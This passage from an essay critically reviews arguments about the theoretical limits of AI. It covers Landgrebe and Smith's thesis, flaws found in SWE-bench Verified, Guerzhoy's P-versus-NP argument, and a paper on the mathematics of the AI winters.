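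Landgrebe and Smith also make a prediction that is easier to test, that strict evaluations will show that machines cannot "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". Neither OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm nor Claude Code's version of the proof about two hidden layers can have been in the training data, so taken literally the prediction is false. This does not refute their broader thesis, because they distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", which explicit equations can capture, and they could count mathematics as a logic system. Machines working reliably among people for a long time, in conditions that keep changing, would be more relevant evidence.

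Landgrebe and Smith are right that benchmark scores can mislead. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software faults. OpenAI staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Scores could be too low because some tests rejected correct solutions, or too high because models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such flaws do not prove their thesis. It is a claim about every possible machine, so a single counterexample could refute it, but no number of failed machines would prove it.

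Guerzhoy (2026) argues that the existence of people is also evidence. If a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, and doing so is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He concludes that one should not assume P ≠ NP in this debate. His comparison with SAT suggests a third possibility that this argument omits. Intractability is a property of an infinite family of problems, and evolution may have solved an easy member of a hard family. Evolution also had billions of years and did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so its success is not direct evidence about training a network on such samples.

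### Explaining the AI winters

The same theorems also appear in explanations of AI's past setbacks. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) considers two slumps in funding and confidence, one in the mid-1970s and one in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It argues that the leading methods were already fragile because of limits on what they could represent, compute and learn from the available data, though it does not claim that theorems caused the slumps.

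Part of this is plausible for the first slump. The Lighthill Report of 1973 criticized AI for the "combinatorial explosion" of its searches, and Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar estimate that a full search of a chess game would involve about 10^123 positions. But their summary table links the hardness of training threshold networks mostly to the first slump, although Blum and Rivest did not prove this hardness until 1988. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar also say the proof reduces from three-dimensional matching, but it reduces from set splitting. They misstate Telgarsky's theorem too, giving the deeper network 3k layers instead of the 2k³ + 8 used in the proof.

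Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar begin their chapter on the breakthroughs that "ended the winters" with universal approximation, but Cybenko and Hornik published their proofs in 1989, around the start of the second AI winter. Later, the chapter gives more practical reasons for the recovery, such as better activation functions, large data sets and faster hardware.

Their central proposition is that if at least two of the three limits apply to a method, it must have poor approximation, infeasible training or empty guarantees. This adds little to the premises, since each of these problems restates one of the limits and any one limit would already imply the conclusion.

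The criterion also doesn't distinguish past methods from present ones. Fitting networks is still NP-hard in the worst case, and classical guarantees still require far more data than engineers have. The paper's rule of thumb is that a network needs about 3,200 examples per weight. By that rule, the small convolutional network that learned CIFAR-10 from 50,000 examples would have needed about five billion. Two of the three limits therefore apply to that network in theory, yet it trained easily and classified new images well.
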